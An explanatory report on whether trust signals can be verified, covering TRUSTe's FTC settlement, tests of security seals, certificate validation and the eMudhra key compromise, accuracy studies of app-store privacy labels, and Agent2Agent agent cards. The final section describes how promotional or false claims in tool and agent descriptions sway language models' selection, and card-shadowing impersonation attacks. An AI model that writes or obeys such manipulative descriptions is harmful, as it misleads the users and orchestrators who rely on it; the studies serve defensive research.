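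Chris Babel, TRUSTe's chief executive, responded that the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal* (2014) quotes his explanation that TRUSTe reviewed these members when their contracts came up for renewal, which for most was every other year. That makes the lapse smaller, but visitors could not tell from a seal whether TRUSTe had skipped a review of that member.

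The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 12 March 2015 required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and barred it from misrepresenting how, and how often, it reviews companies. TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The payment was less than $200 per missed review, while TRUSTe had charged up to $7,999 a year. In the G − pL model, an L that small deters very little. The order did make repeat violations more expensive, because each one could cost up to $16,000, as the FTC noted when it announced the settlement.

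### How well seal providers tested a faulty shop

Security seals make a more testable claim than privacy seals. The provider scans a website, usually every day or every week, for malware and flaws that an intruder could exploit. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined ten providers that charged between $84 and $2,388 a year. It found 8,302 websites with the providers' seals, more than a third of them shops. Many providers advertised with testimonials from clients whose sales had supposedly risen by 5% to 20%.

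Van Goethem and colleagues built an online shop and planted twelve flaws in it, so they knew what each scan should find. They bought seals or used free trials from eight of the ten providers; the other two required proof of a real business. The best provider found 5 of the 11 flaws that its service covered, two providers found none, and the remaining five found between a quarter and a third. Only four of the eight detected a textbook case of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a site's database.

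Seven of the eight providers found fewer flaws in the test shop than any of three general-purpose scanners that anyone could buy, which found 5, 5 and 6 of the 11. Unusual flaws and the limits of automated scanning therefore don't fully explain the providers' poor results. The two providers that found nothing had only listed the server's open ports and looked for certain files, which cannot reveal most flaws in a web application.

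Real sites with seals also fared badly. Van Goethem and colleagues asked 1,000 of them for permission to attempt a break-in, and nine agreed. The testers had one working day per site and found severe flaws in seven. Four of the nine were shops, and in three of those the testers could order goods at any price they chose. Nine volunteers are too few to estimate a rate for all sites with seals. The researchers found a flaw in another shop before any testing began, when its contact form returned a database error because their message included the word "don't". The site had treated the apostrophe as part of a database command.

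A larger comparison paired 2,238 sites that had seals with sites of similar popularity and subject that didn't. The researchers checked for nine signs of good or bad security practice that are visible from outside. Six showed no significant difference. Sites with seals did better on one, a setting that protects cookies from malicious scripts (42% against 30%), and worse on two, including protection of forms against forged requests (6% against 12%). These signs are only a rough guide to whether anyone can break into a site, but the results don't support the idea that sites with seals are more careful.

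When a scan found a flaw, most providers gave the client a few days to fix it before replacing the seal with an invisible image, so visitors could not tell a site that had failed from one that had never bought a seal. One provider's seal stayed on display whatever the scan found. Van Goethem and colleagues also showed that site owners and intruders could hide problems from the scanners, and that attackers could find vulnerable sites by watching for seals that disappeared.

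### What domain validation proves

Certificates come from companies and non-profits called certification authorities. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, part of the documentation for Google's browser, explains that a certificate binds a domain name to a public key. The basic kind relies on domain validation, which normally runs without human involvement:

1. The website's operator creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. The operator sends the public key and the domain name to an authority.
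2. The authority replies with a random value and tells the operator to publish it at a set address on that domain or in the domain's DNS records, the directory entries that direct traffic to it.
3. The authority looks up the value. If it is there, whoever made the request controls the domain, at least at that moment.
4. The authority signs a certificate containing the domain name, the public key and an expiry date.
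5. When a visitor connects, the browser checks the authority's signature, the name and the date. The server then proves that it holds the private key.

The browser has now verified that the connection is encrypted and that the domain's owner has authorised the server at the other end, but it has no information about who the owner is or what the owner will do with a password. Suppose a fraudster registers mybank-login.example to imitate a bank at mybank.example. The fraudster controls the new domain and can publish the random value like any other domain owner, so the authority makes no mistake in issuing the certificate, and every statement in it is true.

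This is why phishing sites can show a padlock. The non-profit authority Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015, so holding one doesn't even show that the operator spent money. Many people still took the padlock to mean a site was trustworthy. Google replaced it in Chrome with a neutral settings icon in 2023.

### Why browsers stopped displaying company names

Extended validation (EV) certificates were meant to show visitors who was behind a domain. Before issuing one, the certificate authority also checks that a registered company exists and that the applicant acts for it. Browsers used to display the company's name beside the address, often in green.

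Company names are not unique, however. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a genuine EV certificate for it. Browsers displayed the same name that customers would expect from the payments company Stripe, which is registered in Delaware. A phishing site could also use an ordinary certificate, so the display helped only if visitors noticed when it was missing. Google's researchers found that people did not behave more cautiously without it. In September 2019 Chrome moved the company name into a panel that users have to click to open, and Firefox did the same in October.

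EV certificates still exist, and they require stricter checks than domain-validated certificates. Browsers dropped the special display because people did not act on the extra information, and no software used it to make decisions for them.

### Public logs of every certificate

Domain validation has its own weakness, since any authority a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any domain. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves a certificate for google.com, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google's security could not have prevented this, and a browser checking the certificate would have found a valid signature from a trusted authority.

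Certificate Transparency uses public logs to make false certificates visible. A certificate authority submits each certificate to independent logs, which return signed timestamps as a promise to publish it. The blogger Jxck (2026) explains in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* that browsers reject a certificate without these timestamps, so an attacker can't avoid the logs. Anyone can search the logs, so a company that monitors them for its own domain will see a certificate it never requested and can have it revoked. The logs expose a false certificate only after an authority has signed it, and only if someone checks them.

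Browser makers also decide which authorities to trust. Each keeps a list, called a root store, and its browser shows a full-page warning for certificates from authorities not on the list. On 30 May 2025, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from the authorities Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock after 31 July. It cited a pattern of compliance failures and broken commitments to improve. Certificates with a log timestamp up to the cutoff continued to work, which gave websites time to switch. The timestamp makes the cutoff hard to evade, because an authority could backdate a certificate but not an independent log. Google (2024) had used the same method against Entrust, a much larger authority, with blocking starting on 12 November 2024.

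This gives a handful of companies great power over certificate authorities, including those that have done nothing wrong. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives authorities and their customers until 15 March 2027 to replace an entire class of keys that Google no longer considers strong enough.

### Eight keys that anyone could guess

In October 2026 browsers acted much faster against eMudhra, an Indian authority. Eight of its intermediate certificates, which an authority uses to sign other certificates, had private keys that were easy to guess. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) explains why. Each private key is a whole number *d*, and the public key is *d* × *G*, a fixed point *G* on a curve added to itself *d* times under special rules. Computing the public key from *d* is easy. Finding *d* from the public key is impractical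 if *d* is a random number with about 10¹¹⁵ possible values, but all eight of eMudhra's were below 256, and one was 4. Helme, a security researcher, calculated 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on until the results matched the certificates, and found all eight private keys in less than a second.

With any of these keys, an attacker could have forged a certificate for any website. The flaw dated from April 2025. On 17 October 2026 a researcher using the name Wayne reported it to the browser makers and attached a message signed with each of the eight private keys. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public page about the incident, lets anyone check those signatures against the certificates. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

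eMudhra blamed an error in the procedure for generating keys. According to Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, its shares fell 40% in two days, and on 22 October it announced that it would stop issuing website certificates altogether. Browser makers were not satisfied with its answers about how it handled its other keys. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* accordingly set 16 November 2026 as the last log date for certificates under eMudhra's remaining root.

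Anyone could have found the flaw from public files for a year and a half, but nobody reported it. The certificates passed every structural check, much as a false P3P policy made of valid tokens did, and the flaw would show up only if someone tried small values of *d*. Hanno (2026) recounts in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* that a contributor proposed this test in November 2025 for badkeys, a tool that searches for weak keys. Hanno, who develops badkeys, had already generated a list that included the key 4 and was regularly scanning the certificates of all current authorities, but held off while looking for a more elegant method.

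The logs contained no website certificates signed with the eight keys, so browsers that require log timestamps could not have accepted a forgery. But Helme points out that most programs that connect to the web without a browser, including those written in Python, Java or Node.js, don't check the logs and, by default, don't check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Many AI agents run on such software, so an orchestrator fetching an agent card may apply weaker checks to the vendor's domain than a person's browser would.

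Even so, Wayne needed nothing from eMudhra except its public certificates, and Chrome blocked them within hours. TRUSTe missed reviews for about seven years, and the FTC's final order came more than two years after that period ended. Outsiders had no public record that would have shown a missing review. A log of review dates could have exposed the gap, but not whether the reviews were any good. Certificates avoid that difficulty because their claims are very narrow. The accounting firm's software can use a certificate to establish that it has reached the payroll vendor's domain, but the certificate has no bearing on "safe for personal data", which is as broad as any claim on a TRUSTe seal.

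## Privacy labels in app stores

Apple and Google tried to make privacy claims narrower by having developers fill in a form. Developers tick the kinds of data their app collects and what they use it for, and the store displays the answers on the app's page as a privacy label. Apple has required a label for every new or updated app since December 2020, and Google introduced its version, the Data safety section, in 2022. People read these labels themselves, usually while deciding whether to install an app, whereas P3P policies are read by browsers.

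### The two forms

Apple's form begins with four types of data use. GWUSEC's *Privacy Label Observatory Wiki*, a site from George Washington University, defines them roughly as follows:

- *Data Used to Track You*: the developer may use the data to follow people across other companies' apps and websites, or may share it with advertising networks and data brokers.
- *Data Linked to You*: the developer ties the data to the user's identity.
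- *Data Not Linked to You*: the developer removes identifying details from the data.
- *Data Not Collected*: the app collects nothing. A developer who chooses this cannot choose any other type and has no further questions to answer.

For linked and unlinked data, the developer also selects from six purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising, and from 32 kinds of data. The answers must cover all data collected by other companies' code inside the app. Apple counts data as "collected" only if it leaves the phone and someone stores it longer than the immediate request requires, as Koch, Wessels and colleagues explain in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022).

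*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) reports that Google's form covers 38 kinds of data in 14 categories. Developers list the data they collect separately from the data the app shares with third parties, and they answer questions about security, such as whether the app encrypts data in transit. They do not have to declare data that the app processes only on the phone, according to *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of Android security.

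Neither store vouches for developers' answers. Apple warned in fine print that "this information has not been verified by Apple", MacRumors reported soon after the launch in *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels*. According to Khatun and Bello, nobody systematically compares Google Play's labels with privacy policies or with what apps do.

*Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data. Developers can therefore gain installs by leaving such data off the label, whether or not the omission is deliberate.

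### How often labels disagree with other evidence

In the first public test, in 2021, Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* spot-checked apps and found more than a dozen with misleading or false labels. One, a game called Satisfying Slime Simulator, was labelled as collecting no data but sent the phone's advertising identifier to Facebook, Google and others. Readers can't calculate an error rate from these findings without knowing how many apps Fowler checked.

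Researchers then tested labels in bulk. Koch and colleagues recorded what apps sent over the network, and *Lalaine* (2022) describes a tool that runs apps and monitors their code. Ali and colleagues compared Apple's labels with privacy policies. Khatun and Bello did the same for Google's labels, as did Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues in *PrivPRISM* (2026). Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues compared the labels developers gave the same app in both stores in *Comparing Privacy Labels of Applications in Android and iOS* (2023).

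| Study | Store | Label compared with | Apps compared | Share with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | Apple | Network traffic | 1,016 | 27% |
| *Lalaine* | Apple | Running behaviour | 5,102 | 67% |
| Ali and colleagues | Apple | Privacy policy | 474,669 | 48% |
| Silva and colleagues | Google | Privacy policy | 7,770 games | 53% |
| Silva and colleagues | Google | Privacy policy | 1,711 other apps | 61% |
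| Khatun and Bello | Google | Privacy policy | 6,051 | Over 90% |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Both | Label in the other store | About 100,000 | At least 60% |

These percentages differ so much mainly because the studies count different things as a mismatch.

### Network traffic

Koch and colleagues loaded an iPhone with recognisable made-up details, such as a random device name. They installed 1,687 popular apps one at a time, granted each app every permission, opened it and recorded its traffic for a minute without touching the screen. They found 276 apps sending data that their labels omitted, which is 16% of all the apps tested and 27% of the 1,016 with known labels. Of the rest, 641 had no label yet, and the researchers could not determine the labels of the other 30.

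This method produces few false alarms, because a random device name is unlikely to appear in an app's traffic by chance. But it misses a lot, because an app may send nothing of interest until the user logs in, and the researchers searched only for values sent in plain text. They therefore describe their results as a lower bound on what apps transmit.

But many of the 276 mismatches were minor. Apps most often sent the version number of the phone's operating system, which Koch and colleagues do not consider personal data. Of the 168 apps labelled as collecting nothing, 92 sent the version number and only 8 sent the phone's location. Adding up the study's counts for everything except the version number shows that at most 109 apps, or 11% of those with labels, sent an undeclared location, device name or advertising identifier.

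Apple's definition of "collected" also gives developers a defence, because researchers who see a location leave the phone cannot tell whether the company receiving it stores it or deletes it at once. Like a P3P policy, the label is partly a claim about a server that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Running the apps

*Lalaine* tried to find what a one-minute test misses. The researchers downloaded 366,685 iPhone apps and searched the code for calls to system functions that return sensitive data. They chose 6,332 apps and ran each for three minutes while software tapped buttons and filled in text fields. Their tool recorded what the system functions returned, looked for the same values in the app's traffic, and used a statistical model to infer why the app was sending them. About a fifth of the apps crashed or otherwise failed, which left 5,102.

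Of these apps, 3,423 had a label that did not match the app's behaviour. In 3,281 apps, the developer did not declare some of the data. In 1,628, the developer declared the data but gave a wrong purpose, and in 677 the developer gave only some of the purposes. An app could have more than one of these faults.

The researchers sampled only apps whose code requested sensitive data or whose label already disagreed with the privacy policy, so the 67% is not an estimate for the whole App Store. On the other hand, the tool missed many mismatches, often because it could not get past a login screen. It found only about 61% of the mismatches that four students found when they explored a random set of apps by hand. The students found mismatches in 64 of the 81 apps they could test. About 89% of the mismatches the tool reported were real.

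Google's labels seem to be no more accurate when tested this way. Arkalakis and others ran nearly 5,000 Android apps and found that 81% misrepresented their data practices, according to Silva and colleagues.

### Privacy policies

Software can read the privacy policies of half a million apps much faster than researchers can run the apps. Ali and colleagues trained a language model to classify each paragraph of a policy, used the results to work out which label the policy implied, and compared that with the app's actual label. For 228,539 of the 474,669 apps, the developer wrote in the policy that the app collects data linked to users but did not declare this in the label.

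The "Data Not Collected" label conflicted with privacy policies most often. Ali and colleagues report that 97% of the apps carrying it had a policy indicating that they did collect data. Some of these policies may describe only anonymous data, but in 131,310 of the 172,924 cases (76%) the policy described collecting data linked to users. The mismatch between labels and policies also varied with price. Only 4% of paid apps had labels declaring linked data, although about three quarters had policies that described collecting it.

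If an app's privacy label and privacy policy don't match, at least one of them is wrong or imprecise, and it may be the policy. Lawyers often write policies broadly enough to cover a company's website and all its other products. Ali and colleagues estimate that 65% of the apps they evaluated may use policies based on templates. One developer told a later research team that the company's policy "was always much broader than the app store labels".

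Silva and colleagues found some evidence that privacy labels leave out more than privacy policies do. They searched the code of Android games for possible requests for sensitive data, such as location and financial information. The developers' policies covered 66.8% of these requests, and their labels covered only 36.4%. Both may leave out less than these figures suggest, because some of the code may never run.

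Khatun and Bello's figure of over 90% needs more caution. They compared each app's label and policy on 14 categories of data, separately for collection and sharing, and counted the app as inconsistent if any of the 28 comparisons showed a mismatch. If every label were consistent with its policy, but the language model that read the policies got 1 comparison in 20 wrong, about 76% of the apps (1 − 0.95²⁸) would still appear inconsistent. Their finding that about a third of the individual disclosures disagreed is more informative, because an error rate of 1 in 20 could not explain that many.

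### The same app in two stores

Khandelwal and colleagues compared apps' Apple and Google labels with each other, without using privacy policies. They matched about 100,000 apps that had labels in both stores in November 2022 and translated Google's categories into Apple's. At least 60% of the apps had different labels in the two stores. TikTok, for example, declared on its Google label that it used contact lists for advertising, but did not list them as collected data on its Apple label.

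Some of these differences are innocent. The two versions of an app may contain different third-party code, the translation between the two forms is imperfect, and an app counted as inconsistent if its labels differed on even one purpose for one kind of data. Google's deadline for completing the form had also passed only four months earlier.

For 22% of the apps, the developer declared data collection or sharing in one store and no data collection in the other. Unless the two versions of such an app behave differently, one of the labels is wrong. For example, the Google label for KineMaster, a video editor with over 400 million downloads, listed no data collection, while its Apple label listed location and identifiers.

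A store could run this comparison itself with little effort, since both labels are public. It could also look for contradictions within a label, as Internet Explorer could have done with P3P tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues found 12,600 Android apps whose developers claimed to encrypt data in transit even though the apps had not requested permission to use the network. Koch and colleagues found 91 iPhone apps whose developers claimed to collect phone numbers without linking them to the user.

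### Labels that nobody updates

A label can also become false after the developer has filled it in correctly. *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the labels of 926,240 iPhone apps from July 2021 to October 2024. Only 51,364 apps (5.5%) changed their label, and 87% of those did so once. By November 2025 the share had risen to 7.4% or 9.6% (the paper gives both figures).

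Some developers said they hadn't updated their labels because their apps hadn't changed, and those labels may still be accurate. But the way developers maintain labels makes errors likely. They fill in the form on Apple's website, separately from the tools they use to build the app, so nothing prompts them to revisit it when they add an advertising package. In large companies, the legal team may choose the label without the programmers checking it. One developer who kept a popular app's label up to date admitted that the labels of less popular apps were probably out of date.

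Most of the developers Alsahdi and colleagues interviewed had no formal way of checking their labels. One said that after Apple approved an app, "we just assume it's good to go". But Apple had told users that it did not verify the information, so Apple and the developers could each assume that the other had checked it.

When developers did change a label, they usually declared more data. About 42% of the changes added "Data Used to Track You", and 27% replaced "Data Not Collected" with something else. Some of these developers had begun collecting more data, including one who had switched from anonymous to targeted advertisements because they paid better. Others were correcting an earlier mistake.

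The changes did little to bring labels into line with privacy policies. Alsahdi and colleagues used the language model from Ali and colleagues to measure the distance between label and policy before and after each change:

| Part of the label | Apps that moved closer to the policy | Apps that moved further away |
|---|---|---|
| Types of data use | 11,596 (54%) | 9,942 (46%) |
| Categories of data | 9,637 (47%) | 10,981 (53%) |

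This is close to chance. The new labels may still have been more truthful than the old ones, because the policies are an unreliable benchmark. One developer had an outdated policy that still mentioned an advertising service the app no longer used. If a developer removes such a service and updates only the label, the label becomes more accurate but matches the policy less closely.

### Honest ignorance or deliberate inflation

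Much of the evidence suggests that developers don't know what their own apps collect. Most apps contain other companies' code for advertising, analytics or notifications, which developers add without seeing what data it sends. One developer told Alsahdi and colleagues, "We're not the ones actually seeing the data." In the *Lalaine* tests, 97% of the undeclared data from games went to third parties.

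Developers often can't get reliable instructions from the suppliers of the packages they use. *Lalaine* found that only 18 of the 30 most popular packages had instructions from their makers on how to fill in Apple's form, and 14 of these were incomplete, wrong or vague. The paper reports that Flurry, an analytics package, collected precise locations from 76 apps. Its makers' instructions did not tell developers to declare location data, so a developer who followed them would have published a false label.

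The errors are also consistent with ignorance. Some developers declare more than they collect, which they would not do if they were only trying to look good. On Google Play, 11.5% of apps declared that they collected or shared precise locations but lacked permission to obtain them. Some developers also admit to collecting data in one store and deny it in the other, which is hard to explain as an attempt to look good. In the *Lalaine* tests, developers most often left out technical information about the device, which would put off few customers.

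Other cases are difficult to attribute to ignorance. A trade union's app sent members' social security numbers through OneSignal, a notification service, without declaring this in its label. OneSignal receives personal details only if the developer writes code to send them. *Lalaine* also found 169 apps that passed sensitive data to websites through the phone's browser, where Apple's rules did not clearly require disclosure. The developers of 347 apps declared data as necessary for the app to function when the apps were using it for advertising. That could be carelessness, but the mistake also makes a label more attractive.

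Developers know that labels affect their image. Several told Alsahdi and colleagues that labels helped them market their apps as privacy-friendly, and one worried that a long label would "scare some people off". Another said that Apple approved apps much faster if they collected no user data. These answers show that developers have a motive to overstate an app's privacy on its label, but not that any of these developers did so. Of the 7,000 developers who received an email, only 128 replied, mostly hobbyists or people at small companies, and someone who had knowingly published a false label had little reason to reply.

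Ignorance probably explains most of the omissions and deliberate inflation a smaller share, though none of these studies can show how much smaller. The two are hard to separate because developers have little reason to learn what their apps collect. Investigating a third-party package takes time, and finding undeclared tracking leads to a worse label and perhaps fewer installs. "Data Not Collected" is the most flattering answer on Apple's form and the quickest to give. Alsahdi and colleagues suspect that unsure developers choose it when an update forces them to answer.

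The vendor of an AI agent can be in the same position. If its payroll agent sends files to another company's model or tool, the vendor may sincerely declare that nobody retains the data, even though it has no way to know whether that is true.

### What Apple and Google have done

After Fowler's article, Apple said it carried out "routine and ongoing audits" of labels and worked with developers to correct errors. It warned that it might reject updates or remove apps if developers did not comply. According to *KeyDroid*, Google can also block updates or remove an app if the app's behaviour does not match its label.

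The audits did not prevent the mismatches that Koch and colleagues found later in 2021. Koch and colleagues concluded that Apple was apparently not validating labels when it approved apps, even though their own small team showed that a basic check was feasible. The *Lalaine* tool could run about 600 apps a day on four phones. At that rate, 400 phones could check all 926,240 apps in the Alsahdi study in about 15 days. Apple would still miss whatever an app does behind a login, but it would catch many labels like the one for Satisfying Slime Simulator.

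Developers also seem to lose little when a false label is exposed. The makers of Match 3D, another game on Fowler's list, had declared that it collected only data not linked to the user, but the game sent an identifier to more than a dozen companies. After the article, they changed the label to admit tracking. If the usual consequence is having to correct the form, L in the G − pL model is close to zero, and more frequent audits would deter few deliberate false claims. Audits could still help honest developers. Some Android developers updated their labels merely because Khandelwal and colleagues had emailed them questions about their practices.

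None of these studies compares apps that a store audited with similar apps it did not audit, so they cannot show whether enforcement made labels more accurate. Alsahdi and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of a store's action. In June 2023 Apple announced privacy manifests, files in which the makers of third-party packages declare what their code collects. The share of apps that had ever changed their label had taken nearly two years to reach 2.9% in May 2023, then rose to 5.2% by January 2024. The timing suggests that developers responded to better information or to the prospect of closer scrutiny. But the study had no comparison group, and the manifests are self-reported by the companies that had previously published faulty instructions.

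Apple had more direct success with a technical restriction. Since 2021 an iPhone app has needed the user's permission to read the advertising identifier, and without permission the system returns a string of zeros. Koch and colleagues saw 282 apps send this identifier, including 70 that had not declared that they collected identifiers for tracking, but all 282 sent only zeros. Apps can still track people in other ways, as MacRumors pointed out, but the restriction protected this identifier whether or not an app's label was true.

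## Agent cards in the Agent2Agent protocol

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a vendor can call its agent safe in its own words in the agent card, beside the description of what the agent does. A2A has no fixed questions like the ones Apple makes app developers answer about the data they collect. The orchestrator's language model reads both the safety claim and the description when it chooses an agent.

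### The fourteen fields

Version 1.0 of the protocol, which Ghumare dates to March 2026, defines 14 fields for a card, eight of them required. The table follows Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, and adds the likely result if a vendor fills in a field wrongly.

| Field | Required | Contents | Likely result if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | The agent's name (free text) | None |
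| `description` | Yes | What the agent does (free text) | None that the client can see |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Addresses and protocol versions, in order of preference | The call fails or reaches the wrong server |
| `version` | Yes | The agent's version number | None |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Optional A2A functions, such as streaming | Requests for the function fail |
| `defaultInputModes` | Yes | File types the agent accepts | The agent rejects the file |
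| `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | File types the agent returns | The client cannot read the result |
| `skills` | Yes | Tasks the agent can do, with descriptions, keywords and sample prompts (free text) | Bad work, which the client may not notice |
| `provider` | No | The vendor's name and website (free text) | None |
| `documentationUrl` | No | Link to further documentation | A broken link |
| `securitySchemes` | No | Ways for a client to log in | The login fails |
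| `securityRequirements` | No | Which of those ways the client must use | The login fails |
| `signatures` | No | Digital signatures of the card | Verification fails, if the client verifies |
| `iconUrl` | No | Link to a picture | A missing picture |

A vendor that fills in a technical field of its agent card incorrectly usually finds out quickly, because calls fail. Ghumare gives the example of push notifications, which report progress on a long task. If the card does not declare them, the vendor's server must answer any request for them with a specific error. The card has no field for safety claims, and the two fields with "security" in their names cover only how a client logs in. Vendors therefore put safety claims in `description` or `skills`, where a false claim causes no error.

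The protocol allows more structure through extensions, which are additions to A2A with their own identifiers and parameters. A vendor can list them under `capabilities`. Vendors could agree on a data retention extension with a fixed set of answers, much like a privacy label, but each vendor would still select its own answers.

### A payroll card from discovery to invocation

Here is a card that an invented vendor might publish for the accounting firm's payroll job, without the web addresses:

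```json
{
  "name": "Ledgerleaf Payroll Reader",
  "description": "Returns overtime totals from payroll files.
                  Read-only, audited, safe for personal data.",
  "supportedInterfaces": [ ... ],
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "overtime-totals",
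    "name": "Overtime totals",
    "description": "Adds up overtime per employee. Never stores files.",
    "tags": ["payroll", "gdpr-compliant"],
    "examples": ["Total the overtime in these 400 payslips"]
  }]
}
```

The vendor makes five safety claims here, including one in a keyword (GDPR is the European Union's data protection law). The orchestrator handles them as follows:

1. *Discovery.* The orchestrator adds the standard path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` to the vendor's domain and downloads the card.
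2. *Reading.* After the format check, the free text enters the model's context, where "Never stores files" looks no different from "Adds up overtime per employee".
3. *Selection.* The model compares the card with any others and picks an agent. Ghumare explains that a routing agent decides from the `skills` field, so the sample prompts are "closer to product copy than to documentation".
4. *Invocation.* The orchestrator takes the first interface on the list that it supports and sends the payroll files. The vendor's server reports the state of the task, such as working or completed, and returns the totals.

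A2A treats the remote agent as opaque by design. The orchestrator receives the task's state and result, but no information about the agent's tools, memory or model.

### Signing is optional on both sides

A signature shows which key signed the card, not whether a claim on it such as "audited" is true. Signing is optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In the AG2 framework, developers switch on signing and verification separately, so a vendor can sign a card and no client may verify the signature.

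Each entry in `signatures` contains a signature and a header that identifies the algorithm and key used. A card can have several entries, so a vendor can introduce a new key while clients still rely on the old one. Each signature covers everything in the card except the `signatures` field.

Verification helps most against impostors. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send work. An attacker can also break into a real vendor's website and replace the card there. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this worse than setting up a fraudulent new domain, because clients may already trust the vendor. A client that holds the vendor's public key will detect both attacks, unless the attacker has also stolen the private key.

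A genuine card can still describe the wrong program. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) points out that nothing inherently ties a card's metadata to the running software. Its follow-up, *Who really built that?* (2026), describes Rossoctl, a tool for managing agents on a shared computing platform. Rossoctl gives each running agent a cryptographic identity and verifies that identity before trusting the card. This suits a company that controls the platform its agents run on, but the accounting firm doesn't control the payroll vendor's machines.

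### How much work self-praise wins

The free text in an agent card affects which agent a language model chooses. Most measurements of this effect concern tools, which models also choose by reading short descriptions that vendors write.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of tools that differed only in their descriptions. They ran each of 258 requests with the tools in both orders, because position alone has a large effect. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The researchers then added a sentence to one description, claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, both used that tool more than seven times as often as the original. Combining several edits raised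 the ratio above eleven.

Newer models still respond to praise. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Each model chose between two tools with equivalent descriptions, one of which also included four kinds of praise with no checkable content, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". The praise raised that tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. If two equally good agents would otherwise split 1,000 tasks evenly, a 43-point shift would give 930 tasks to the agent with praise in its description.

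Wang also tested checkable claims, such as a forecast resolution of 9 km. A checkable claim brought an agent about as much work as a single superlative. Vendors therefore don't get their agents selected more often by replacing "world-class" with a figure that someone could disprove.

Praise sometimes led a model to choose a tool that could not do the task. In one test, a user needed to process a 300 MB file, and the praised tool had a 5 MB limit. Nano chose it in 80% of trials, compared with 50% without the praise. Across four applications with numeric limits, praise raised nano's choice of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. When a tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it, however much it was praised.

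More encouragingly, praise almost never led the models to choose a tool that requested access to data the task did not need. The user's request in that test stated that the task needed no personal data, so explicit requirements may protect a user better than leaving the model to infer them. But the vendor had disclosed the excessive access in the tool's description. If a vendor hides it, the model has nothing to compare against the user's requirements.

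Neither study tested a safety claim such as "audited". The closest is Wang's appeal to authority, "Vouched for by well-known software architects". It gained 24 points with mini but only 7 with nano, and the gain with nano was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The benefit of falsely claiming to be "audited" therefore probably depends heavily on the orchestrator's model.

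Self-praise also pushes honest competitors to promote themselves. In tests on ten models, Faghih and colleagues found that models correctly used a tool with assertive wording in 81.8% of cases and its plainly described rival in 7.3%. When the rival's description combined several promotional edits, the assertive tool's figure fell to 36.8% and the rival's rose to 38.3%. A vendor with a plain description can therefore win back its share by adding promotional wording, but the wording then doesn't help anyone choose between the two tools.

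Wang compared several remedies. In an exploratory test of five models, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of them and had little effect on DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour. Listing the tools' limits in structured fields and removing the sales text worked better, raising nano's correct choices on numeric limits from 49% to 88%. Nano had already chosen correctly in 84% of trials with ordinary prose and no praise, so most of the benefit came from weakening the praise.

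Wang recommends that registries show limits as fields, hide sales text from agents and randomise the order of listings. A registry of agent cards could do all three, which would remove much of the reward for words like "world-class". But a vendor can put a false claim in a field as easily as in a sentence, as P3P showed.

### 310 cards from 36 million domains

To see what vendors write in their agent cards, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested the standard card path on 36.1 million registered domains from a public web index of March 2026. They found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

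That is a small number for a standard with wide industry backing. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations and reports production use in several industries. Much of that use may be on private networks or through addresses that partners exchange directly, which a public search would miss. Technical errors also make some cards unusable. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counts 65 organisations that publish a card, but only ten publish one that a client following the standard can read.

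Two people independently labelled the 310 cards and agreed on 300 of them. Because most cards were plainly harmless, the two labellers could often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussion, the final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

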